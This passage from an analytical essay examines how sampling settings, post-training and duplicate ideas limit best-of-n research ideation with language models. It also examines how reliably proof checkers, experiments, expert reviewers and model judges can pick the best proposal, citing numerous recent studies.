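The language models were limited by more than the information they were given. A simple statistical model trained on the same personal records and on other participants' answers to the same questions explained 9% and 15% of the variance in two datasets, while the language model explained 4% and 5%. The other participants' answers gave the statistical model an advantage that an operator facing a new problem would lack. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than the older GPT-4.1 in the first dataset, although more capable models have appeared since.

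After Peng and colleagues further trained GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers, the spread of its answers rose from 63% of the human figure to 93%. But the question-specific part it recovered fell from 4.3% of the variance in deviations to 1.7%. An operator who checked only whether the output varied as much as the researcher's would have judged this model the better emulation, even though much of its extra variety didn't match the participants' own.

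Ideas may also differ from survey answers. In one study by Peng and colleagues, raters who didn't know each idea's source rated the twins' ideas 3.32 for creativity on average and human ideas 3.20. If the twins' ideas also vary less, a twin could still be the worse choice for generating a large pool of ideas.

### What temperature and truncation do

Sampling settings can suppress a model's rarest ideas even if its tail is perfectly calibrated. A language model writes one token at a time, and the temperature *T* adjusts the probabilities used to choose each token. Sampling raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability towards likely tokens, and higher ones shift it towards unlikely tokens.

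Suppose a good proposal departs from a routine one at a single word, where the good proposal's word has a probability of 0.1% and the routine word has a probability of 99.9%. Suppose also that each of the proposal's 300 words has a 0.1% chance of being a mistake that ruins the argument.

| Temperature | Chance of the good idea | Chance of a ruinous mistake | Chance of the good idea with no such mistake |
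|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.005% | 1.5% | 0.005% |
| 1 | 0.10% | 26% | 0.07% |
| 1.2 | 0.32% | 61% | 0.12% |
| 1.5 | 0.99% | 95% | 0.05% |

Lowering the temperature to 0.7, the setting used in the Dennett study, removes nearly all the mistakes but makes the good idea 19 times rarer. Raising the temperature slightly helps in this example, but a larger increase ruins more good proposals than it adds. Changing the temperature can't restore only the good ideas, because it affects all rare words alike.

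Truncation has a stronger effect because it removes unlikely words entirely. One common method keeps only the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to at least, say, 95%. In the example, the routine word alone exceeds 95%, so the good idea's probability becomes zero and no number of samples will produce it.

Operators use these settings to keep output coherent. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) finds that even large models accumulate errors as they write longer texts, and that truncation and further training keep long texts coherent but make them less diverse. It also finds that temperatures below 1 raise the log loss on human text, so the settings that make output more coherent also make it a worse imitation of human writing.

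### What post-training does

After a model learns to predict text, developers usually post-train it on example answers and reward it for answers that people prefer or that pass automatic checks. In one standard method, training ideally multiplies each output's probability by a factor proportional to e^(*r*/*β*), where *r* is the output's reward and a larger *β* keeps the model closer to its starting point. If raters give an unfamiliar but good idea a reward 3*β* below that of a typical answer, the idea becomes about 20 times rarer relative to that answer. Post-training thus filters the base distribution, and the filter makes errors that the operator didn't choose.

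In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how much variety each stage of post-training removes. They used Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after every stage, and drew 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks. They mainly measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

| Change in diversity, as a share of the starting model's | Reasoning version | Direct-answer version |
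|---|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | −62% | −38% |
| After learning from preferred and rejected answers | −4% | −23% |
| After reinforcement learning on automatic checks | +4% | −5% |
| Diversity left | 38% | 34% |

Models that went straight to reinforcement learning, without the two earlier stages, kept 93% of their diversity. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the reasoning version lost so much at the first stage because its examples came from only two other models. Turning off its written reasoning lowered accuracy on hard tasks but didn't restore the diversity. Some of the loss was among correct answers. When the researchers compared only those, 83% of the decline remained on a test of following instructions and 38% on a set of programming tasks.

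A model whose answers vary less can still produce at least as many good ideas. The review *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) describes a study of programming in which models trained on preferences gave more distinct valid answers than their starting models, mainly because more of their answers were valid. Post-training may well be worthwhile for an operator who wants good ideas from any source. But it distorts how often a particular researcher's ideas appear, so a version of the model from before post-training is a better place to start if the operator wants those ideas at the researcher's own rates.

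Developers can undo some of the distortion when they know the right distribution. In one experiment in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026), the model Qwen3-14B chose Wednesday 80% of the time when asked for a weekday. After calibration training, the share of its most common answer fell to about 40%. Nobody knows the right distribution for a researcher's ideas, so the only training target is the few proposals the researcher has left behind.

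## How many different ideas does a large pool contain?

The earlier table of expected bests assumes that every draw brings a new idea with its own quality. But an emulated researcher often proposes the same idea twice in different words. The second copy has the same true value as the first, so it can't improve the best idea in the pool. The expected best therefore depends on the effective number of ideas, which is the number left after the operator merges near-duplicates.

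Suppose an emulated researcher has ten stock ideas for a problem, each with a 9% chance of appearing in any draw, and 1,000 rarer ideas that share the remaining 10% equally. A pool of 1,000 draws will contain about 90 copies of each stock idea and about 95 different rare ideas, for a total of about 105 different ideas. If the ideas' values follow a bell curve, the expected best is about 2.5 standard deviations above average, compared with 3.24 if all 1,000 draws were different ideas. A pool of 10,000 draws contains about 640 different ideas, and its expected best is 3.1 instead of 3.85.

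Even these figures are upper limits, because different ideas can be variations on a theme and succeed or fail together. If the values of any two ideas have a correlation of *ρ*, the expected gain is multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*). With a correlation of 0.3, the 105 ideas give about the same expected gain as 35 unrelated ones.

Copies also give a fallible filter more chances to overrate an idea. If the filter scores 90 copies of a mediocre idea separately, with an independent error each time, the highest score will be too high by about 2.5 standard deviations of the error. Averaging the copies' scores instead gives a more accurate score than scoring a single copy.

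Many researchers measure variety with the exponential of the Shannon entropy, −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the share of the pool that expresses idea *i*. If *k* ideas are equally common, this measure equals *k*. For the pool of 1,000 above, it is about 17, because the stock ideas take up 90% of the draws. A good filter can find a rare idea that appears only once, so the plain count of 105 ideas is a better guide to what selection can achieve.

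### The experiment with 4,000 ideas per topic

Much of the later work builds on *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* by Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024). They recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing. Of these, 49 wrote one proposal each and 79 reviewed proposals (24 did both). The writers chose among seven topics, all about better ways of prompting language models, and earned $300 each, with $1,000 bonuses for the five best proposals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced proposals on the same topics. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in a uniform style, and the reviewers did not know which proposals humans had written.

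The study compared 49 human proposals with 49 that a model had ranked highest in its own output and 49 that the first author had picked from that output by hand.

| Average score (1 to 10) | Human | Model, ranked by a model | Model, picked by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

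The advantage in novelty was statistically significant in every analysis of the reviews. The small difference in overall score between human proposals and those ranked by a model was not statistically significant. The reviewers judged written proposals that nobody had yet carried out.

The comparison was also between ideas selected from a large pool and human proposals that were closer to single draws. Thirty-seven of the 49 human writers thought of their idea on the spot, and on average the writers ranked their proposals in the top 43% of their past ideas.

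The model wrote 4,000 short seed ideas per topic. Each prompt included ten relevant papers chosen at random and the titles of all earlier ideas, with an instruction not to repeat them. The researchers converted each idea into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They counted an idea as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier idea exceeded 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas were not duplicates, and the number of distinct ideas levelled off as the model kept writing. If quality follows a bell curve, the expected best of 200 ideas is 2.7 standard deviations above average, compared with 3.6 for 4,000 distinct ideas.

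Model judges helped little in choosing among the remaining ideas. Si and colleagues tested how well judges could separate the top quarter of proposals from the bottom quarter, where guessing gives 50%. One half of the human reviewers agreed with the other half 56.1% of the time. The best model judge agreed with the reviewers 53.3% of the time, and the others between 43% and 52%.

### How reliable is the count?

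The figure of 200 is sensitive to mistaken matches, because each new idea has to differ from every earlier one. Suppose all 4,000 ideas were different, but one pair in 200 exceeded the threshold by accident. If these accidents were independent, the *k*-th idea would survive with probability 0.995^(*k*−1). The expected number of survivors, the sum of these probabilities, would be 200, and the running total would level off as it did in the experiment. Si and colleagues chose the threshold after inspecting pairs by hand, so much of the repetition was probably real, but the plateau doesn't show that the model could generate only 200 different ideas.

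*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) examined a similarity threshold of 0.8 with a different embedding model and a range of open-ended prompts. Between 20% and 32% of pairs of responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas exceeded it. Wording also affects similarity. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) gives an example in which two machine-written product ideas, a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, had a similarity of 0.71, while two people's suggestions to eat fruit every day had a similarity of only 0.37.

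*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) examined product ideas for students. As the number of machine-written ideas grew from 100 to 1,000, the pool kept covering more of the range of possible ideas, without reaching a plateau. Its coverage almost matched that of human ideas, although the model rarely reached some regions that people had explored.

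To judge whether more draws are worthwhile, an operator can count the ideas that have appeared exactly once and divide by the number of draws. The result is roughly the chance that the next draw will produce a new idea. In the example with ten stock ideas, about 90 ideas appear exactly once in 1,000 draws, so that chance is about 9%.

### Sameness within and across models

Models also repeat themselves on tasks other than generating research ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai et al., 2025) drew 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. For 79% of model-request pairs, the average similarity among the answers exceeded 0.8. Average similarities between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two versions of Qwen wrote an identical motto for a social media page.

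Schaeffer and colleagues dispute how much convergence the earlier study shows. Answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so even pairs that express different ideas typically have a similarity of about 0.7. Pairs in the earlier study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas did, so the answers do converge somewhat, but less than the raw figures suggest.

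They also classified 750 metaphors for time by what each compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, and the other 36 comparisons were much rarer, as with the stock and rare ideas in the example above. The entropy measure gave an effective number of 6.2, which fell to 1.9 when they left out answers that offered several metaphors. Of the 37 comparisons, 26 appeared only in those answers, which suggests that asking for a list can produce ideas that single answers rarely contain.

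Nobody has a good human baseline for repeated sampling. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.857 among one model's answers, 0.750 between different models and 0.657 between people. However, the human figure compares answers from about three different authors per prompt, not repeated answers from one person.

### Three causes of repetition

One cause of repetition is that the imitated researcher has favourite ideas. Deng and colleagues asked people and GPT-4o for ten fitness products in a row and found that both kept returning to similar themes. They classified each idea by its area of fitness, the need it met and the form of the product, so an idea could add at most three new categories. People added 1.020 new categories per idea, and GPT-4o added 1.023. More faithful emulation would not remove this kind of repetition, because a calibrated model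 has to reproduce it.

Training can also narrow a model's output. In the experiment by Karouzos and colleagues, post-training removed about two thirds of the diversity, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes such losses partly to raters who prefer familiar text. Newer models do not necessarily produce more varied ideas. Deng and colleagues compared the first ideas from groups of ten people with those from groups of ten separate sessions with a model. The people's ideas covered 14.3 categories on average, GPT-4o's covered 8.7, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol's covered 4.2. Ten identical ideas would cover 3. More faithful emulation would remove this narrowing, because the researcher's own ideas are not narrowed in this way.

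The remaining cause is that every sample starts from the same prompt. A real researcher returns to a problem on different days, after reading different papers and talking to different people. A model that perfectly reproduced what the researcher would say on one morning would still miss that variation. The operator has to add it by changing what the emulated researcher has just read or worked on.

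Changing the prompt can make the ideas much more varied. Deng and colleagues gave each session a randomly chosen persona, such as a retired politician or an ink chemist. The first ideas from ten sessions then covered 9.5 different combinations of categories, compared with 6.0 without personas and 9.0 for ten people. So the model could produce more variety than it showed by default. But each persona is a different person, so these results don't show how much variety an operator could get from one researcher in different circumstances.

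### Ways to get more variety

Rewording the request is the easiest way to try to get more varied ideas, but it may mostly change the wording of the answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternative prompts, including one that asked the model to avoid the metaphor most models would choose. All five made the embeddings more varied. Under the strongest prompts, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily have been chance.

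Another method, verbalized sampling, has the model list several answers with a probability for each, and a program then picks one at random using those probabilities. This could help if a model can describe a distribution of answers better than it can sample from it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) describes a model that produced the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs. But *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as, or worse than, asking for all the answers at once.

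Several systems add criticism and revision. In *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (2025), Ueda, Hirota and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write 100 ideas for each of the seven topics used by Si and colleagues. Without criticism, 69% of the ideas were distinct at the 0.8 threshold. One round of self-criticism raised this to 77%, and four rounds raised it to 86%. Giving the proposer a specialist persona, such as a physicist working on AI, raised the share from 77% to 81%. These percentages aren't comparable with the 5% that survived in the earlier experiment, because an idea in a pool of 100 has far fewer others to duplicate.

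*Enhancing Research Idea Generation through Combinatorial Innovation and Multi-Agent Iterative Search Strategies* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) describes a team of simulated researchers with backgrounds taken from real authors. The team searched the literature and revised its ideas over three rounds. About 90% of its ideas were distinct, compared with 68% for the method of Si and colleagues on a small pool. Model judges placed its ideas between rejected and accepted conference papers. But Chen and Zhang had first removed the system's lower-scoring ideas, while they drew the rejected papers at random.

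### Searching for ideas that researchers would miss

In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) looked for research directions that make sense but that few researchers would think of. They broke 16,068 papers on language models into 273 recurring building blocks, called idea atoms, and considered every combination of three, about 3.35 million. One model learned which atoms tend to appear together in papers and scored each combination for coherence. Another learned which atoms tend to appear in the same researcher's work and scored each combination for availability, meaning how close it was to the interests of some group among 39,791 authors.

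The sampler favours combinations with high coherence and low availability, and a parameter *β* between 0 and 1 sets the weight on low availability. Artiles and colleagues chose *β* = 0.7, kept the top 300 combinations and had Claude Opus 4.7 turn them into proposals. They measured variety with the Vendi score, an entropy measure that accounts for ideas that share some atoms.

| How the 300 combinations were chosen | Effective number of ideas |
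|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, 300 separate requests | 56.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 300 separate requests | 97.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one request for all 300 | 182.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one request for all 300 | 197.9 |
| Alien sampler | 225.2 |
| At random | 250.4 |

The sampler covered four times as many distinct directions as Claude did in separate requests, but only 14% more than Claude did when it could see its whole list. Changing Claude's prompt was therefore enough to get most of the fourfold gain.

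A test on later papers gives some evidence that the scores are meaningful. Using only papers from before 2025, Artiles and colleagues selected 10,000 of 1.14 million combinations by coherence alone. These included 762 of the 2,424 combinations that appeared in 2025 papers, compared with 21 expected by chance. Only 29 of the 762 had not appeared in any earlier paper. With *β* at 0.4, the number of new combinations rose to 40, compared with about 12 expected by chance, but the total number of matches fell to 453. With *β* at 0.9, the method found none.

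Unlike an emulated researcher, the sampler is meant to find ideas that existing researchers are unlikely to have. The argument that an imitator never does anything its user wouldn't do is therefore less reassuring about the sampler's output.

### Does variety cost quality?

Ten raters with postgraduate degrees judged ten ideas from each method. They gave the sampler and Claude the same average score for overall quality, 4.03, and random combinations 3.75. Artiles and colleagues then had an automated system run small experiments on the ideas and write reports, which GPT-5.5 compared in pairs. On average, the sampler's reports ranked at the 63rd percentile, Claude's at the 57th, and those from random combinations at the 30th, although the random combinations were the most varied.

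To check GPT-5.5's judgments, the researchers asked 50 people with relevant expertise to compare ten pairs of reports. GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. Because there were only ten pairs, GPT-5.5's true rate of agreement with experts could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. Two of the researchers co-founded the company that funded the work, and that company develops commercial tools for finding research ideas.

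The evidence for the other methods is weaker. In Ueda and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 judged the more varied sets about as good as the ideas from a single round of self-criticism, and no person rated the ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether their prompts affected quality.

Best-of-*n* can benefit from more varied ideas even if their average quality is somewhat lower. If Claude's 56 ideas and the sampler's 225 were unrelated and their quality followed the same bell curve, the larger set's expected best would be about 0.49 standard deviations higher. With a perfect filter, the extra variety would therefore help unless it lowered average quality by more than 0.49 standard deviations. With a filter whose scores have a correlation of 0.3 with true value, that limit falls to 0.15. A comparison of ten ideas per method has a standard error of about 0.45 standard deviations even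 if the ratings are perfect, so the tie between the sampler and Claude doesn't rule out a drop in average quality large enough to cancel the gain from variety.

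## Can people or models recognise the best research idea?

The filters available to an operator vary widely in reliability, and the most reliable ones apply to the fewest ideas. Proof checkers are the most reliable and almost never accept a wrong proof. Experiments with a fixed measure come next, followed by experts judging untested proposals. Language models that read proposals are usually the least reliable, although some specially trained ones do better.

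### Proof checkers

A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from axioms or earlier theorems by fixed rules. It practically never accepts a wrong proof, so larger pools keep helping. If the good ideas in the running example were correct proofs, a pool of 10,000 draws would almost certainly contain at least one, and the checker would find it without anyone reading the others.

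The proof checker accepts only formal language, so it rejects a correct proof in ordinary prose until someone translates it. This strictness means the operator needs to draw more samples. A prose proof that nobody has formalised deserves much less trust than a formally checked one, even if the same model wrote both. Informal automatic checkers let many errors through, as in the experiment by Rao and colleagues. An operator with many machine-written results should therefore count the formally checked ones separately.

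The main remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't mean what its author intended. For example, a definition might contain a mistake that prevents any object from satisfying it, so any theorem about such objects is trivially true. Drawing many samples increases this risk if the model writes its own statements, because trivial statements are the easiest to prove. If the operator chooses the statement before sampling, people only have to check one statement, however many proofs the model attempts.

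A theorem that passes a proof checker can still be dull. Proof checkers work best on open problems, which mathematicians have already decided are worth solving. They can't rank an emulated mathematician's new definitions or conjectures by how fruitful those will be.

### Experiments with a fixed measure

In some fields, an operator can try every idea. *RTASTE* (Kanke, 2026) gave six current models seven recent papers on language processing. Each model proposed five small experiments per paper, once alone and once as a team of several copies. It predicted whether each result would pass a threshold it had set, and ranked the five from most to least worth pursuing. Another model then attempted all 415 experiments, and 412 produced a result.

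When a model worked alone, proposing and running five experiments cost $15.31 on average, or about $3 each. At that price, testing 1,000 proposals would cost about $3,000, which may be less than paying experts to read them. But each experiment had at most 45 minutes on a single graphics processor, so this works only for ideas that show some effect on a small scale.

How well an experiment filters ideas also depends on its measure of success. Four sets of proposals in Kanke's study included a test of whether a model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. Three of these tests required a difference of 5 percentage points and passed. The fourth required 8 points and failed, although the model reviewers thought that all four results supported the hypothesis. The reviewers still found the evidence informative in half of all the sound experiments that failed their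 own threshold. An operator who kept only the experiments that passed would have favoured proposals with easy thresholds, so the operator rather than the proposer should set the measure.

The result also depends on which model runs the experiment. Three model auditors judged that 18% of the experiments run by Claude Opus 5.5 were unsound, compared with 3% for GPT-6.1 Sol. A programming mistake can make a good idea fail this filter.

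### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

Most research takes much longer to test, so someone has to choose what to try. The 2024 idea study described earlier found that reviewers preferred a model's proposals to those of human experts, but nobody had yet carried out the proposals. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry them out.

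Each researcher chose preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. Nineteen carried out a human idea and 24 an idea from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had three months and spent 103 hours on average. They could change details such as datasets and baselines, but not the proposed method. Each wrote a short paper on the results. Fifty-eight reviewers then wrote 181 reviews, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

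| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before execution, reviewers scored how effective they expected each idea to be, and the model's ideas led by 6.00 to 4.83. After execution, they scored the results, and the human ideas led by 4.78 to 4.13. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The human lead after execution is less certain, because none of the final differences is statistically significant when each idea counts once.

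On the reviewers' scale, a 3 for effectiveness means a method mostly matched existing ones, and a 5 means mixed results. The typical idea from either source therefore brought little or no clear improvement.

Si and colleagues looked for reasons in the changes to the projects and in the written reviews. Six of the model's ideas proposed studies with human raters, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money, but leaving out those six did not change the conclusions. The reviews were more informative. Before execution, reviewers often assumed a method would work and asked how exciting it would be if it did. Afterwards, almost all reviewers discussed the measured performance, and they noticed missing baselines and high computing requirements that earlier reviewers had rarely mentioned.

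Selection may also have contributed, because the model's proposals, unlike the human ones, were the best of a large pool. Fresh reviews would remove the resulting winner's curse if the new reviewers' mistakes were independent of the ranker's. But if the ranker and the reviewers both overrate ambitious-sounding proposals, more reviews won't correct the error, and it will become apparent only when the ideas are executed. The study can't separate this explanation from the possibility that the model's ideas were weaker than they looked.

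The study gives no sign that expert readers could tell beforehand which of these ideas would work. The correlation between effectiveness scores given before and after the projects was 0.17 for the model's ideas and 0.02 for the human ones. For excitement, the correlation among the model's ideas was −0.32. With so few projects, these figures are very imprecise, and the true correlation for the effectiveness of the model's ideas could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.54. Noise in the later scores also lowers the correlation.

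### How far experts agree with one another

Experts judge research better when they can read the finished paper. In 2014 the machine learning conference NeurIPS sent 166 submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on 26% of them. The second committee rejected about half of the papers the first accepted. If each committee's scores were normally distributed and it accepted the highest-scoring papers, the correlation between the two committees' scores was about 0.5. Each committee's scores would then have a correlation of about 0.7 (the square root of 0.5) with whatever the two sets of scores had in common.

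That is a useful filter if the committees' shared judgement reflects true value rather than fashion. But each committee drew on several reviewers, who could see the results.

In *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured agreement on proposals alone. They gave 14 language models and ten versions of research agents the same lists of earlier papers and asked each for a proposal. Then 105 computer science researchers compared pairs of proposals more than 6,000 times, without knowing which systems had written them.

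When two or more experts judged the same pair, they agreed on overall quality 56.8% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.61, which seems to indicate much stronger agreement. Ties may explain part of the difference. The researchers counted a tie as half a vote for each side, which could mean that two experts who both called a tie counted as only half an agreement. The 56.8% figure probably understates how much the experts agreed, because the best model judge matched their verdicts more often than they matched each other.

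### Model judges lean towards approval

Model judges are cheap enough to run on a pool of any size, but they approve too many ideas. For *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, another machine learning conference, and removed the results. They labelled each proposal sound or unsound using the reviewers' soundness scores for the paper, and left out papers with middling scores. Twelve models then judged whether the planned experiments could properly test the hypothesis.

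With an ordinary prompt, the models accepted 91.8% of sound proposals on average, but also 74.0% of unsound ones. When instructed to reject any proposal that wasn't clearly strong, they accepted 36.2% of sound proposals and 19.9% of unsound ones.

The original reviewers had seen results that the models were not given, so some of the models' apparent mistakes could be due to missing information. To check this, Ho and colleagues had 12 researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the same text that the models were given. The models still accepted 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound.

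GPT-5.4 approved 77% of 100 sound proposals, but only 1% after severe mismatches between hypothesis and experiment were inserted into them. A model judge can therefore filter obviously flawed proposals out of a large pool, even if it misses subtler problems.

For best-of-*n*, the ratio between the acceptance rates for sound and unsound proposals matters most. By the averages above, the ordinary prompt multiplies the ratio of sound to unsound proposals by 1.24, and the strict prompt by 1.8. With the strict prompt, one version of Qwen3.5 accepted 16.8% of sound proposals and 4.4% of unsound ones, which multiplies the ratio by 3.8. Ho and colleagues' balanced measure ranks that judge poorly because it rejects so many sound proposals, but an operator who can easily draw more samples might prefer it. With the same prompt, GPT-5.4 was too strict and rejected all 1,099 proposals.

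Even a ratio of 3.8 would only raise the share of good proposals in the running example from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 260. A sound proposal also isn't necessarily a good one, since a flawless experiment can test a trivial hypothesis.

Model judges may also reward good writing over evidence. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, showed a judge 26 pairs of ideas, each made up of an idea that its authors had carried out and an untested rewrite of it. When it read only the final text, the judge preferred the untested version in ten pairs, and letting it search the literature did not prevent this.

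The problem is harder to detect when similar models write and judge the proposals. In *IdeaScientist*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained a system to write proposals and reported that it beat several stronger commercial models. Both the system and the judge in the main comparison were based on Qwen3.6-27B. They acknowledge evidence that model judges can score their own output more favourably, and they checked their measures with other methods and manual annotation. But an operator who has only such a judge can't easily tell whether a proposal scored higher because it was better or because the judge was biased towards it.

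### Training a model to forecast results

The most encouraging results come from models trained on the outcomes of past research. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from public language-processing leaderboards, which rank methods by their performance on a task. A model had to pick which of two methods had scored higher, given descriptions of both with the results removed.

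Language models often favour whichever option comes first, so each model saw every pair in both orders and got credit only if it was right both times. Random guessing would score 25%. A small model with 8 billion parameters scored 77.1% after training on these pairs, while GPT-5 scored 61.1% without such training.

The small model may have learned which families of methods tended to win on these leaderboards, since the training and test ideas came from the same years. That knowledge would help less with an idea unlike anything in the record. On leaderboards from other fields, with papers from 2024 onwards, the best trained versions scored 46% to 49%, about the same as GPT-5. The best version scored 67.5% on a separate set of idea pairs built by another group, so the skill transfers to some extent. Mule and colleagues have not yet tested the model as a filter on a pool of new ideas.

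Kanke's study is closer to that use, because the models chose among their own new proposals. In 38% of cases, their first choice was the experiment that the auditors valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the models tended to write obvious experiments first and rank them highly. Choosing the first experiment the model wrote worked about as well. The model's ranking was ahead by 3 percentage points, with a plausible range from 8 points behind to 15 ahead. The auditors were also language models and may have shared the proposers' preferences, so even the 38% is weak evidence of good judgment.

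### What these accuracies would gain

Suppose, as in the earlier calculations, that scores and true values are jointly normal with correlation *r*. For two randomly chosen proposals, the filter prefers the better one with probability

*A* = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π.

Solving for the correlation gives *r* = sin(π(*A* − 1/2)). An accuracy of 60% corresponds to an *r* of 0.31, 70% to 0.59 and 80% to 0.81. Multiplying *r* by 3.24 gives the expected gain from the best of 1,000.

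Two rows of the table below need a different calculation. Mule and colleagues did not pick the leaderboard pairs at random, but chose ideas whose results differed by about one, two or three standard deviations. For a difference of one standard deviation, the filter is right with probability Φ(*r*/√(2(1 − *r*²))), and the trained model's accuracy on those pairs implies an *r* of roughly 0.6 to 0.75. The range reflects uncertainty about how often the model changed its answer when the order changed. For Kanke's study, *r* is the correlation at which the top-scoring of five proposals is also the best 38% of the time.

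| Filter | What the result measures | Implied *r* | Gain from best of 1,000 (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median model judge, Chen and colleagues | Agreement with an expert's preference | 0.44 | 1.4 |
| Best model judge, Chen and colleagues | Agreement with an expert's preference | 0.65 | 2.1 |
| Trained model, Mule and colleagues | Performance on language benchmarks | 0.6–0.75 | 1.9–2.4 |
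| Models choosing among their own ideas, Kanke | Agreement with model auditors | 0.44 | 1.4 |
| Experts reading model ideas, Si and colleagues | Effectiveness after execution | 0.17 | 0.6 |
| Experts reading human ideas, Si and colleagues | Effectiveness after execution | 0.02 | 0.1 |

The rows are not directly comparable, because each measures success differently. The best judge in the study by Chen and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, agreed with the experts on overall quality 72.56% of the time, compared with 50.57% for guessing. But expert preference is only useful if it predicts what works. If the judge's scores are related to real effectiveness only through what experts like, we should multiply the judge's correlation with the experts (0.65) by the experts' correlation with effectiveness (0.17). The resulting *r* is 0.11, so the idea the judge ranks highest out of 1,000 would be, on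 average, only 0.36 standard deviations more effective than the mean. The experts' correlation is too uncertain for this to be a real estimate, but it shows that a judge can score well on a benchmark and still add little when selecting research projects.

Even the 72.56% accuracy may not carry over to proposals from a single emulated researcher. The arena compared proposals from 24 systems of very different strength. Some wrote detailed plans, while others wrote little more than an abstract. Based on the published ratings, a judge that always chose the higher-rated system's proposal would have been right about 72% of the time. The real judges may have recognised more than the differences between systems, but their accuracy doesn't prove it. Those differences no longer help when all the proposals come from the same emulated researcher.

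### Accuracy among the top few

Best-of-*n* also requires the judge to make harder comparisons than those in a typical benchmark. If quality follows a bell curve, the best two of 1,000 proposals differ by only about 0.3 standard deviations on average. A judge whose scores correlate with true quality at *r* = 0.65 picks the better of two random proposals about 73% of the time, but the better of those top two only about 57% of the time.

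That calculation assumes that the judge is equally noisy at every level of quality. It could be much worse at judging the best proposals without anyone noticing. Suppose a judge with the same *r* scored the top 1% of proposals no higher than randomly chosen ones, perhaps because it mistook unfamiliar ideas for bad ones. Only about 2% of random pairs contain a proposal from the top 1%, so its accuracy on random pairs would fall by less than one percentage point. Yet in a pool of 1,000, it would pick the best proposal no more often than a random draw.

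Human review may have a milder version of this fault. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the NeurIPS experiment, looked at its papers again seven years later in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Higher review scores went with more citations among rejected papers, but not among accepted ones. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of value, and any correlation is harder to see within a narrow range of scores. The result is still relevant because best-of-*n* selects ideas from the top of the range.

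An operator should therefore test a filter on pairs of strong proposals as well as on random pairs. This is expensive, because strong proposals are rare and someone has to carry out both to learn which is better. A cheaper approach is to use the unreliable filter only to discard the worst proposals, and to run experiments on the rest.

### Ideas that nothing can check

Conceptual work on AI alignment is among the hardest cases for this approach. Suppose an emulated researcher argues that a certain way of training AI systems would keep them honest even after they became more capable than their human supervisors. No proof checker can assess this until someone defines "honest" formally, and choosing the definition may be most of the problem. An experiment on today's systems doesn't settle it either, because the claim is about systems nobody has built. If the argument is wrong, people may find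 out only after relying on it.

That leaves expert review and model judges. Kanke cites an Anthropic study, *TASTE*, as finding that model judges matched expert preferences between AI safety research proposals little better than chance. Even a model that matched those preferences perfectly would repeat the experts' errors, and the size of those errors is hard to measure in a field with few settled results.

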